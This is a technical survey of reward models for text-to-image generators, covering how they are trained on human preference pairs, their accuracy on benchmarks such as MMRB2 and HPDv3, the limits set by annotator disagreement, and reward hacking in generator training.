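# Reward models for text-to-image generation: benchmarks, reference values and blind spots

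## How image reward models are built and used

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn a written prompt into an image. A reward model takes the prompt and the image and returns a score meant to predict how people would judge the image. Because human judgements are slow and costly to collect, researchers since 2023 have trained reward models on records of people's choices and used the scores as a proxy for what people want from an image. Developers use the scores to rank generators, pick the best of several images, and train generators to produce images that score higher.

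People want at least two things from a generated image. It should look good, and it should be faithful, meaning that it shows everything the prompt asks for and contradicts none of it. A reward model combines both qualities into one score, and the weight of each depends on whose choices the model learned from and what instructions those people had.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. They start from an array of random noise. At each step, a neural network uses the noisy array and the prompt to estimate which direction leads towards a clean image, and the sampling program moves the array a short way in that direction. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 40 such steps and found that good and bad results became distinguishable after about 30. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt,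 and some images come out much better than others.

Left to itself, this process often gives images that match the prompt only loosely. Early remedies needed a separate classifier to steer the sampling, as *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) recounts. Ho and Salimans removed that need in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network that sometimes received the condition (here, the prompt) and sometimes an empty placeholder, then combined its two estimates at every sampling step:

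guided estimate = γ × (estimate with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (estimate without it)

The number γ is the guidance scale. At 0 the generator ignores the prompt, and at 1 it follows the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1 it also moves away from the unprompted estimate (*Understanding Diffusion Models*, 2022). *Reflected Flow Matching* (2024), a paper on flow models, gives the same formula. Other papers define the scale differently. *GENIE* (2022) multiplies the prompted estimate by 1 + w and subtracts w times the unprompted one, so w = γ − 1, and a scale of w = 6.5 is the same as γ = 7.5.

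The guidance scale matters when interpreting reward scores because it changes how images look without changing the generator. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found in *Pick-a-Pic* that users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images made at 3. This preference for stronger guidance has limits, and *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that one widely used reward score keeps rising after the images have begun to degrade.

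### From human choices to a score

The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: two images made from one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. To learn from such pairs, researchers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the general problem of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives image A the score r(A) and image B the score r(B), then

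P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two images score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is about 0.45, the chance that a person prefers the first image is 1/1.45, or 69%, compared with 50% when the scores are equal.

Training turns this probability into a loss, a number that the training program tries to make small:

loss = −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

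In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose the first image and 1.17 if they chose the second. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The pairs that change the weights most are those where the reward model assigns a high probability to the image the person rejected.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any probability, so zero has no special meaning, and a score of 1.2 from one reward model is not comparable with 1.2 from another. The loss also compares only images made from the same prompt, so it does not set a common baseline for scores across prompts. A comparison of two generators is therefore fair only when both generate images from the same prompts.

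Papers write the loss in several ways. Kirstain and colleagues describe theirs as the gap between the user's choice and the predicted probabilities, which lets them record a tie as half a vote for each image. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that this reduces to the same expression when a pair has a clear winner. When annotators rank a group of images, researchers split the ranking into pairs, so nine images give up to 36 pairs. HPSv3 departs from the standard method by assigning each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single value. It then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' curves, which is meant to reduce the effect of inconsistent labels.

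### Families of scorer

The simplest scorers rate the image without using the prompt, so they don't penalize a good picture for showing the wrong subject. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the common aesthetic predictor, a small network that uses the output of an existing image encoder to rate images from 1 to 10. It was trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures.

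CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs from the internet, converts a text and an image into a vector each and measures how closely the two vectors' directions match. Without further training, it roughly measures how well an image matches a prompt but predicts people's preferences poorly. Most preference models from 2023 were made by fine-tuning CLIP on human choices. ImageReward instead used BLIP, a related model that combines text and image information before producing a score, whereas CLIP encodes the two separately.

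| Reward model | Year | Built on | Human judgements behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2023 | CLIP | 25,205 choices by 2,659 Discord users |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts, from hired annotators |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 645,090 pairs, from hired annotators |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL | About 1.5 million pairs from several datasets |

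Even closely related reward models report scores in different units. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained HPSv2 with a learned scaling factor but report its scores as the CLIP similarity times 100. The difference between two published HPSv2 scores therefore converts into a Bradley–Terry probability only if the learned factor is also 100.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text together and normally outputs text. Ma and colleagues added a small network that outputs a score, then retrained the whole model. With the same training set-up, this larger model predicted human choices better than CLIP did.

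Instead of training a reward model, a developer can prompt a vision-language model to act as a judge. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) treats these judges as a separate category from trained Bradley–Terry scorers. A judge can compare two images directly, or take one image with a written rule and return the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". Judges can catch a wrong object count or a misplaced object if their instructions tell them to check for these errors. But someone has to write the instructions, and they may not match what people care about. The paper's own system falls between the two categories because a vision-language model proposes the rules, and 256 preference pairs determine which ones to keep and how to weight them.

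Detectors and question checklists measure how faithfully an image follows its prompt. They don't try to predict preference, and they leave out most of what makes a picture attractive. An object detector lists the objects it finds in an image and their positions, and a program compares the list with the prompt. A checklist breaks the prompt into yes/no questions (is there a snowball? is the hat behind it?), has a judge model answer them, and reports the share answered "yes".

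The trained models from 2023 are old for this field, and most of their training images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries, but they are still in use. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lists PickScore, ImageReward, the HPS series and MPS (a 2024 preference model) as routine tools for steering, fine-tuning and evaluating generators. Kao and colleagues still measure new methods against ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Neither paper tests the original HPS, which its successors have replaced.

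### What "preferred" means in each dataset

A reward model can only learn the preference that its annotators expressed, and the datasets asked for different things.

The preference data for the original HPS was collected without instructions. Wu, Sun and their co-authors searched the logs of a Discord channel where a bot offered a user several images, and counted the one the user sent back for refinement as preferred. For Pick-a-Pic, users of a web app wrote their own prompts, received two images, and clicked the one they liked better or called a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. According to Mannering and colleagues, the on-screen instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer." The person judging knew what they had hoped to get, including whatever the prompt left out, and nobody told them how to weigh beauty against accuracy.

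For ImageRewardDB, the dataset for ImageReward, hired annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, alignment with the text and fidelity, then ranked the images in the group. Fidelity here means that the objects themselves are correct, which is separate from whether the image matches the prompt. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn should have one horn. Annotators were supposed to put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases, except when one image clearly matched the text better and was only slightly worse on the other two.

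The HPDv2 rules, written for HPSv2, give more weight to appearance. If one image is more appealing and better executed, it ranks higher even when the other fits the prompt more closely. Fit to the prompt determines the ranking only when the images are otherwise similar. In one example from the guidelines, for a cat with two horns on its head, a clean image with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred one with severe structural faults.

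Annotators for HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, considered detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how well the image matched the text, and were reminded, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the shared choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless labels, but also pairs on which people really differ. HPSv3's training data also includes samples from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and HPDv2, and choices by Midjourney users, so the model's score combines several meanings of "preferred".

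Under all the written annotation instructions, a well-made image can rank above one that matches the prompt more faithfully. A reward model that scores an attractive image with the wrong contents above a plain one with the right contents may therefore be accurately reproducing the instructions its annotators followed.

There is some direct evidence that the wording of instructions affects how people rank images. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, under instructions that mentioned either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". Participants believed that every face was AI-generated, but half were real photographs, and the analysis used only those. Under both instructions, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, and this tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). The sample is small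 and covers only faces, so the study supports an effect of wording but doesn't show how large it is for images in general.

Later researchers also reuse Pick-a-Pic's prompts without asking the question its users answered. *SCALE* (2026) drew prompts from Pick-a-Pic for a study with 20 participants but told them to consider text alignment, visual quality and photorealism, so their votes reflect slightly different judgements from those PickScore predicts. Any single score also averages over people's preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers to fit separate rewards for 631 of its most active users, which assumes that their tastes differ.

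### Ranking, selection and training

Comparing generators is the least demanding use of a reward model. A researcher runs each generator on a fixed list of prompts, scores the images and averages the scores. The HPSv2 benchmark has 3,200 prompts in four styles, and the HPDv3 benchmark has 12,000 in twelve categories. Researchers came to use these averages for comparisons they had previously made with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs and ignores the prompts. If nobody chose the images or the settings with the score in mind, the reward model's random errors largely cancel in the average. Any consistent bias remains, and it favors a generator whose usual style happens to suit the reward model.

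Errors in the score matter more in best-of-n selection, where the user generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. That image's high score usually reflects both real quality and some overestimation by the model, and a larger n raises the chance that the group includes an overestimated image.

When a reward model has selected the images, its own score can be a poor guide to how much the selection improved them. In Xu and colleagues' results with 64 images per prompt, unselected images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 0.11 on ImageReward. Images picked by PickScore averaged 0.70, and people preferred them to the unselected ones 72% of the time. Images picked by ImageReward itself averaged 1.34, almost twice as high, but people preferred them to the unselected ones only 73% of the time.

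The damage is still limited, because every candidate comes from the unmodified generator. Ma and colleagues loosen that limit by repeating the selection. Their program adds noise to the winning image, generates a new batch from it and selects again. Average HPSv3 scores rose from 11.59 to 12.84 over four rounds. When they used PickScore to select images in the same procedure, the results were oversaturated and contained things that did not fit the prompt.

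Training the generator on the reward model's scores removes this limit. Xu and colleagues' method runs the generator up to a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40, predicts the finished image from there and scores it. It then works backwards through the calculation to find which changes to the generator's weights would raise the score. Reinforcement learning methods such as DanceGRPO instead generate several images for a prompt, compare each score with the group's average, and make the above-average images more likely. They don't need to work backwards through the reward model.

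Either way, training changes the generator itself over hundreds or thousands of updates, each aimed at raising the score. The generator can drift towards kinds of image that no annotator compared, where no human data constrains the reward model. Xu and colleagues also trained the generator on its original objective, partly to limit this drift.

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. The best-of-64 result is not reward hacking by this definition, because people did prefer the selected images, although the score exaggerated the gain. Diagnosing reward hacking always requires a second measurement, such as human votes or a check against the prompt, because the score can rise whether or not quality improves.

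Kao and colleagues show an image from a generator trained for 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward. The prompt asked only for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, but the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still scored the image highly. Ma and colleagues had earlier seen similar behaviour with HPSv2 as the reward, when the trained generator scattered meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and spots of light across its images. They found much less of this with HPSv3, but judged it from sample images by one old generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, after 300 training iterations. The chef-hat image came from longer training and shows that a generator can exploit HPSv3 too.

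## Agreement with human choices on pairs of images

The usual evidence that a reward model works is its preference accuracy, the share of image pairs in which it scores the human's choice higher. Guessing gives 50%. Nearly every paper that introduces a reward model reports its preference accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the pairs used. HPSv3, for example, gets 85% on one test set and 60% on another.

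### How an agreement test works

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the image a person chose. The pairs are kept out of the model's training data, and the model scores each image separately. If the chosen image scores higher in 769 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 76.9%, regardless of the size of the gap between the scores.

Papers calculate the percentage of agreement in different ways. Xu and colleagues averaged their results per prompt, so a prompt with nine ranked images counts no more than a prompt with four. Ties are harder to handle, because people often can't choose between two images, while a reward model almost never gives two images exactly the same score. Many researchers drop the tied pairs. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the GenAI-Bench test set, and also dropped pairs where voters had called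 both images bad. Dropping ties removes the closest comparisons and makes the test easier. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead kept "tie" as a third possible answer. Random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time, so its percentages aren't directly comparable to two-way accuracies.

A judge model that sees both images at once may favour whichever comes first, so researchers run each pair twice with the order swapped. A judge that always picks the first image scores 50% if each run counts separately, but zero if it has to be right in both orders to get credit. Asking the same question again helps much less than swapping the order. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) took the majority of up to nine answers from each judge. GPT and Gemini models gained about one percentage point and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing, which suggests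 that most of a judge's errors are consistent rather than random.

### The main test sets

| Test set | Prompts | Images | Human labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection | Stable Diffusion images from the same collection | Rankings by hired annotators | 6,399 test pairs over 466 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | Written by users of the web app | Early diffusion models | One choice per pair, by the prompt's writer | About 584,000 pairs in the full dataset |
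| HPDv2 | Photo captions and DiffusionDB prompts, tidied by ChatGPT | Generators up to Stable Diffusion 2.0, some real images | Ten hired annotators | About 798,000 pairs in the full dataset |
| HPDv3 | HPDv2 prompts, Midjourney users' prompts, captions of photographs | 16 generators, including FLUX.1-dev, and real photographs | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair | 1.17 million pairs in the full dataset |
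| GenAI-Bench | Written by visitors to a public voting site | Generators available on that site | Visitors' votes | About 1,700 pairs |
| MMRB2, text-to-image part | Five existing benchmarks | Recent generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4 | Three professional annotators per pair | 1,000 pairs |

Several of these sets use selected annotators as well as selected images. Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, then accepted only annotators who matched the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 randomly drawn pairs. Labels from annotators screened this way are more consistent, but they also lean towards the artists' taste.

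The MJ-Bench test set scores alignment with the prompt and image quality separately. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports image quality scores of 97.6% for HPSv3 and 98.7% for its successor, HPSv3++, which leaves almost no room to tell good reward models apart. Their alignment scores are 69.0% and 69.8%.

This report considers only the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which also covers image editing and other tasks. Hu and colleagues made it hard by choosing prompts that call for legible text, factual knowledge, reasoning or several objects in set positions. One prompt describes a road sign with a list of destinations. Annotators preferred the image with correctly spelled words in the right places, but GPT-4o chose the other, which contained the misspelling "MUSEM", because its sky looked better.

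Nine judge models first compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made which image. The team discarded pairs where the ratings were more than four points apart, the average was close to the midpoint, or the majority vote was a tie. Across the three image-generation tasks, about 5,900 pairs went to annotators and 3,000 were kept.

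The two filters shift the published figures in opposite directions. Removing easy pairs lowers the accuracy of models. For example, if easy pairs and other pairs were equally common, a judge that is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the others would score 80% before the filter and 65% after it. Requiring consensus raises the accuracy of people. Hu and colleagues report over 90% for humans, but they kept only pairs on which the annotators agreed. The gap between that figure and HPSv3's 60% is therefore wider than it would be on a random sample of pairs.

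Because of the consensus filter, careless or divided annotators can't explain much of a reward model's error on MMRB2. The easy-pair filter is more debatable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine filtering judges, but Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the test excludes pairs on which the first two agreed with the other judges. Hu and colleagues argue that the variety of judges and the high threshold keep any bias small. That seems reasonable, because a pair on which 17 of 18 verdicts agree is probably easy for an outside judge too.

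### What current models score

The table includes several reward models newer than HPSv3. HPSv3++ replaces HPSv3's vision-language model with a newer one and adds 212,000 preference pairs of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. It also takes as input an estimate of the generator's capability, inferred from the image, and how far the generator is through reward training.

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, into a reward model. It adds a little noise to the finished image and passes it through the generator's network together with the prompt. A small additional network is trained to convert the internal activations into a score, using the same data mixture as HPSv3.

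DyCoRM and RubricRM both begin by setting criteria for each case. DyCoRM bases them on the prompt and the two images, then compares the images under those criteria. RubricRM gives each criterion a weight, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each one, and picks the image with the higher weighted total. It learned this from worked examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated with access to the human choice. UnifiedReward-Flex, an earlier model, also adapts its assessment to the prompt but sets no explicit weights.

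| Model | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | – | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | – | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 54.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 70.9 | 60.2 |
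| HPSv3++ | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 | 76.3 | – |
| DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 | – | – |
| DyCoRM | 67.2 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 77.2 | – | – |
| UnifiedReward-Flex (8B) | – | – | – | – | 73.4 | 69.2 |
| RubricRM (9B) | – | – | – | – | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 65.8 | – | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 59.2 | 66.2 | 64.5 | – | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | – | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | – | 65.8 | 70.8 |
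| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | 73.9 | 74.4 |

All figures are percentages. For the older reward models and HPSv3, the first four columns come from Ma and colleagues. The newer reward models' figures come from the papers that introduced them, except those for UnifiedReward-Flex, which come from Kan and colleagues. Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the four older sets. The remaining GenAI-Bench figures are from Kan and colleagues, and the MMRB2 column combines their results with those of Hu and colleagues.

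The figures for older models on the first four test sets are identical in the papers by Yang and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues, but that does not necessarily mean the results were replicated. Yang and colleagues report retesting only one entry. They ran the released HPSv3 model on Pick-a-Pic with that dataset's official procedure and got 65.1%, where Ma and colleagues had published 72.8%. Different handling of ties could be one cause. DyCoRM's 73.4% and DiT-Reward's 66.7% on Pick-a-Pic should not be used to rank the two models until someone tests both in the same way.

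The scores in the MMRB2 column are more consistent between papers. Kan and colleagues also got 60.2% for HPSv3, and their scores for PickScore and HPSv2 were within one point of Hu and colleagues' scores.

Whether judge models or trained reward models do better depends on the test. On the four older sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro trail HPSv3 by 9 to 19 points, using HPSv3's original Pick-a-Pic figure. On MMRB2, they lead it by 10 and 14 points respectively. On GenAI-Bench, HPSv3 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but loses to Gemini 3.1 Pro. HPSv3 probably does better on the older sets partly because it trained on data from all four and so learned their annotators' habits. MMRB2's prompts require correct text and reasoning, which favours the knowledge of large general models.

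The most surprising result is HPSv3++'s 86.7% on HPDv3, about ten points above every rival. The first training stage trained a version of HPSv3 on the new Qwen-Image preferences, after which accuracy was 76.5%. Accuracy rose to 86.7% in a second stage, which froze most of the network, reused the aesthetic labels, and added unlabelled images from four generators at different points in their training.

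The model may have learned to recognize stronger generators. HPDv3 mostly pairs images from different sources, so knowing the source would often reveal the winner. Two results suggest this is not the full explanation. A variant whose capability estimator was first trained to identify generators and then frozen reached only 77.8%. The second stage also raised accuracy on pairs from a single generator, from 79.8% to 88.1% for following the text and from 74.7% to 79.1% for aesthetics.

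All these accuracies measure agreement on overall preference. When Qian and colleagues asked models which of two images was better on one named criterion, with ties allowed, HPSv3 got 51.1%, GPT-5 58.8% and DyCoRM 69.7%. HPSv3 was at a disadvantage because the researchers could only append the criterion to its prompt, and it had never trained on such input. But a developer who cares about one thing, such as readable lettering on a poster, can't assume that a model with good overall accuracy judges it well.

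### Why HPSv3 gets 77% on one test and 60% on another

HPSv3's accuracy drops from 76.9% on HPDv3 to 60.2% on MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on older images are less accurate on images from newer and better generators. The results for PickScore and HPSv2 fit this explanation, since the accuracy of both falls sharply from HPDv2 to HPDv3 and again on MMRB2.

Newer generators can't fully explain HPSv3's results, though. DyCoBench-1K, the test set that Qian and colleagues built, contains images from GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Imagen 4 and Seedream 4.0, and HPSv3 still predicts 73.2% of its overall preferences correctly, even with ties counted. DyCoBench seems to be easier than MMRB2 in general, since CLIP without any preference training scores 63.6% on DyCoBench and 51.0% on MMRB2.

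The closeness of the pairs is a better-supported explanation for HPSv3's drop from 76.9% to 60.2%. In MMRB2, 57.4% of pairs contain two images by the same generator, and every leading judge does worse on these pairs. Gemini 3 Pro gets 70.4% of same-generator pairs right and 79.7% of the rest. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in Hu and colleagues' test, gets 59.1% and 71.0%. HPDv3's annotated pairs, by contrast, mostly compare images from different generators, or a generated image with a real photograph. If HPSv3 had the same gap as Qwen3-VL-32B, it would score about 55% on MMRB2's same-generator pairs and 67% on the others. That would explain some of the drop, but 67% is still about ten points below 76.9%.

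HPDv3++, the dataset behind HPSv3++, also shows how HPSv3 handles close pairs, because all its images come from Qwen-Image. Its builders discarded a human label whenever it conflicted with both HPSv3 and a judge model, which is nearly the opposite of how Hu and colleagues filtered. This cut the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000 and the text-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000.

On the remaining pairs, HPSv3 scored 74.5% for aesthetics and 73.3% for text-following. But the filter had removed only pairs on which HPSv3 disagreed with the original label. If the test pairs passed the filter at the same rate as the whole dataset, HPSv3 agreed with only about 53% of the original aesthetic labels (0.745 × 117/164) and 48% of the text-following ones. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that HPSv3 struggles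 to rank several good images from one modern generator.

Differences between annotators probably matter too. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture on other datasets and tested each version on HPDv3. Training on HPDv2 gave 66.6%, on Pick-a-Pic 64.9% and on ImageRewardDB 63.4%. The full mixture, which includes HPDv3's training pairs, gave 76.9%. So about ten points of HPSv3's accuracy on HPDv3, roughly the size of the remaining gap, depend on training with similar pairs labelled by the same group of annotators. The comparison can't separate the effect of the annotators' taste from that of the images' look, since both changed with the dataset.

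Kan and colleagues' results also suggest that this kind of learning transfers poorly. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on plain preference labels, many of them from HPDv3, and it scored 66.4% on MMRB2, slightly below the 66.9% it scored without that training. Training on the same pairs with written criteria and scores attached brought it to 70.3%. Preference training can transfer, however. Hu and colleagues found that UnifiedReward, a trained reward model, scored 59.8%, compared with 50.4% for the general model they matched it with, though UnifiedReward had started from the level of guessing.

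No study has varied the generators, the closeness of the pairs and the annotators one at a time, but on present evidence, close pairs and unfamiliar annotators explain more of HPSv3's drop than new generators do.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People disagree about images, so even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% on labels that each record one person's choice. A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose every pair has a majority view, and each annotator independently matches it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both match the majority view or both miss it:

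agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 65% of the time, the probability q that an annotator chooses the majority's preferred image is (1 + √0.30)/2, or about 0.77. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match about 77% of single labels. No predictor could do better without knowing who the annotator was.

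Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement between their annotators, which gives a limit of 78%. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time, which would put the limit at 83%.

These limits are somewhat high because the formula treats every pair as equally contentious. If everyone agreed on 30% of pairs and the other 70% were a coin toss, two annotators would again agree 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%), but a perfect predictor would also score only 65%. With a mixture of clear and contested pairs, the limit lies between the agreement rate and q.

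For ImageRewardDB, this puts the ceiling between roughly 65% and 78%, perhaps a little higher because of how Xu and colleagues chose the test annotators. ImageReward scored 65.1% in 2023. The best published figure in Ma and colleagues' comparison is 67.5%, for MPS, and the 2026 models in the table score between 66.0% and 67.2%. Accuracy has barely improved, but these figures alone don't show whether reward models have learned nearly all they can from these labels or could still improve by ten points.

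Pooling several people's choices raises the maximum agreement a reward model can reach. If one annotator matches the wider majority view 77% of the time (q = 0.77), the majority of three annotators matches it 87% of the time, and the majority of nine about 97%. Xu and colleagues found a similar rise with ImageReward, which agreed with individual annotators 65.3% of the time and with the annotators' combined choice 70.5% of the time, though the second figure varied widely (± 18.6 points).

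Pooling also explains how reward models can score 85% on HPDv2 even though individual annotators agreed much less often. Ma and colleagues report average "convergence" among annotators of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for HPDv3, defining the term only loosely as agreement among the people who judged a pair. If it means the chance that two annotators agree, q is 0.72 for HPDv2 and 0.86 for HPDv3. If it means the share who sided with the majority, the percentages are already estimates of q. In either case, the percentages describe individual annotators, while each test label combines the choices of about ten people. Ma and colleagues also describe a 90% agreement threshold for HPDv3's labels, so disagreement among annotators can hardly explain why HPSv3 scored only 76.9%.

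A 77% ceiling on agreement is a reasonable caution when interpreting scores on ImageRewardDB, and probably on Pick-a-Pic, where one user labelled each pair. It doesn't explain a low score on HPDv3 or MMRB2.

### Sampling error and wrong labels

A different sample of test pairs would have given a somewhat different accuracy. For accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% on 1,000 pairs, this is 1.55 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points. HPSv3's 60.2% on MMRB2 is compatible with a true accuracy from 57% to 63%, a range that includes PickScore's 58.6%.

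When two models are tested on the same pairs, the margin of error for the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. RubricRM leads UnifiedReward-Flex by 2.8 points on MMRB2. If exactly one of them is right on 30% of pairs, the 95% margin is 3.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. RubricRM's lead of nearly 12 points over HPSv3 is too large to be due to chance.

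Pairs that share a prompt also carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. ImageRewardDB's 6,399 test pairs would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points if they were independent, but they come from only 466 prompts, about 14 pairs each, and many pairs share an image. In the worst case, each prompt contributes only one independent result, and the margin is over 4 points. Recent reward models all differ by less than 4 points on that test, and several differ by less than 1.

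A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. Kan and colleagues found that some GenAI-Bench entries had mismatched images or recorded the wrong preference. They asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. On this subset, HPSv3's agreement with the labels rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%, and RubricRM's from 74.1% to 84.5%.

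Requiring unanimity removes not only mislabeled pairs but also pairs on which the experts differed in taste, where any predictor does worst, so the ten-point rise doesn't measure how many labels were wrong. If HPSv3 did no better than guessing on the removed pairs, then roughly a third of GenAI-Bench failed the check. It is unknown how many of those pairs were mislabeled and how many were matters of taste.

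The order of the leading models hardly changed after the check, which gives some support for using GenAI-Bench to compare models. However, UnifiedReward's score rose only from 69.2% to 72.8%, moving it from above HPSv2 to well below it.

### From pair accuracy to picking the best of several images

Developers care about accuracy mainly because they expect an accurate model to be useful, for instance in best-of-n selection. Hu and colleagues tested this expectation on the four kinds of task in MMRB2. For each kind, they chose an outside benchmark and two generators, one strong and one weaker. Each generator produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven judge models picked a winner by knockout, with four comparisons, then two, then a final. The benchmark's metric then scored the winning image.

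Judges with higher MMRB2 accuracy picked better winners, with a correlation (Pearson's r) above 0.8 for every task and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, the score for images from FLUX, a public generator, rose from 73% to 79% on the text-to-image benchmark GenAI-Bench. This benchmark is different from the set of votes described above, which has the same name.

A judge that is wrong on a third of image pairs from the same generator can still be useful for selection. GPT-5's accuracy on such pairs is 66.8%. In a knockout among eight images from one generator, the best image must win three times in a row. If every comparison were equally hard, it would win the knockout about 30% of the time with GPT-5 as the judge (0.668³), compared with 12.5% under random choice.

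The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only seven judges. With that few, a value of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. All seven were prompted judge models, so the experiment didn't test whether the relation holds for trained reward models such as HPSv3. An automatic metric rather than people rated the winners, so a judge that shares the metric's mistakes would look better than it is. To reduce this risk, Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which benchmarks often use as evaluators.

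Even a strong correlation would not hold during training, where the generator can drift towards images unlike any in the test set. A rare error that lowers a reward model's accuracy by a fraction of a point can then affect most of the generator's images.

DiT-Reward and HPSv3 were trained on the same preference data and score less than one point apart on ImageRewardDB, HPDv2 and HPDv3. When Yang and colleagues trained the same generator with each, both runs ended in reward hacking, but with different faults. Training with HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, while training with DiT-Reward tended to produce muted colours and unrequested faces.

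## Published scores of public generators and how to read a new score against them

An HPSv2 score of 0.32 is hard to interpret without a reference value, meaning the score of a known generator under known conditions. The scale has no natural maximum, and the same number could come from a strong generator on difficult prompts or a weaker one with settings that suit the reward model. Among the unmodified public generators tested in *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the highest score was 30.79, which is 0.308 on the other common scale, so 0.32 looks good by comparison.

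The choice of reference value can change the conclusion, though. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.280 on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, at a guidance scale of 4.5 and 0.207 at a scale of 1. A trained version that scores 0.32 has gained 0.04 over the first score and 0.11 over the second.

### Units, ranges and zero points

| Score | What the number is | Published averages, unmodified generators | Highest average after reward training |
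|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Output of a small network, with no fixed limits | −1.24 to 0.87 | 1.51 |
| PickScore | Cosine similarity times a learned factor | 20.1 to 23.2 | 24.1 |
| HPSv2, HPSv2.1 | Cosine similarity, printed as it is (0.28) or times 100 (28) | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.36 |
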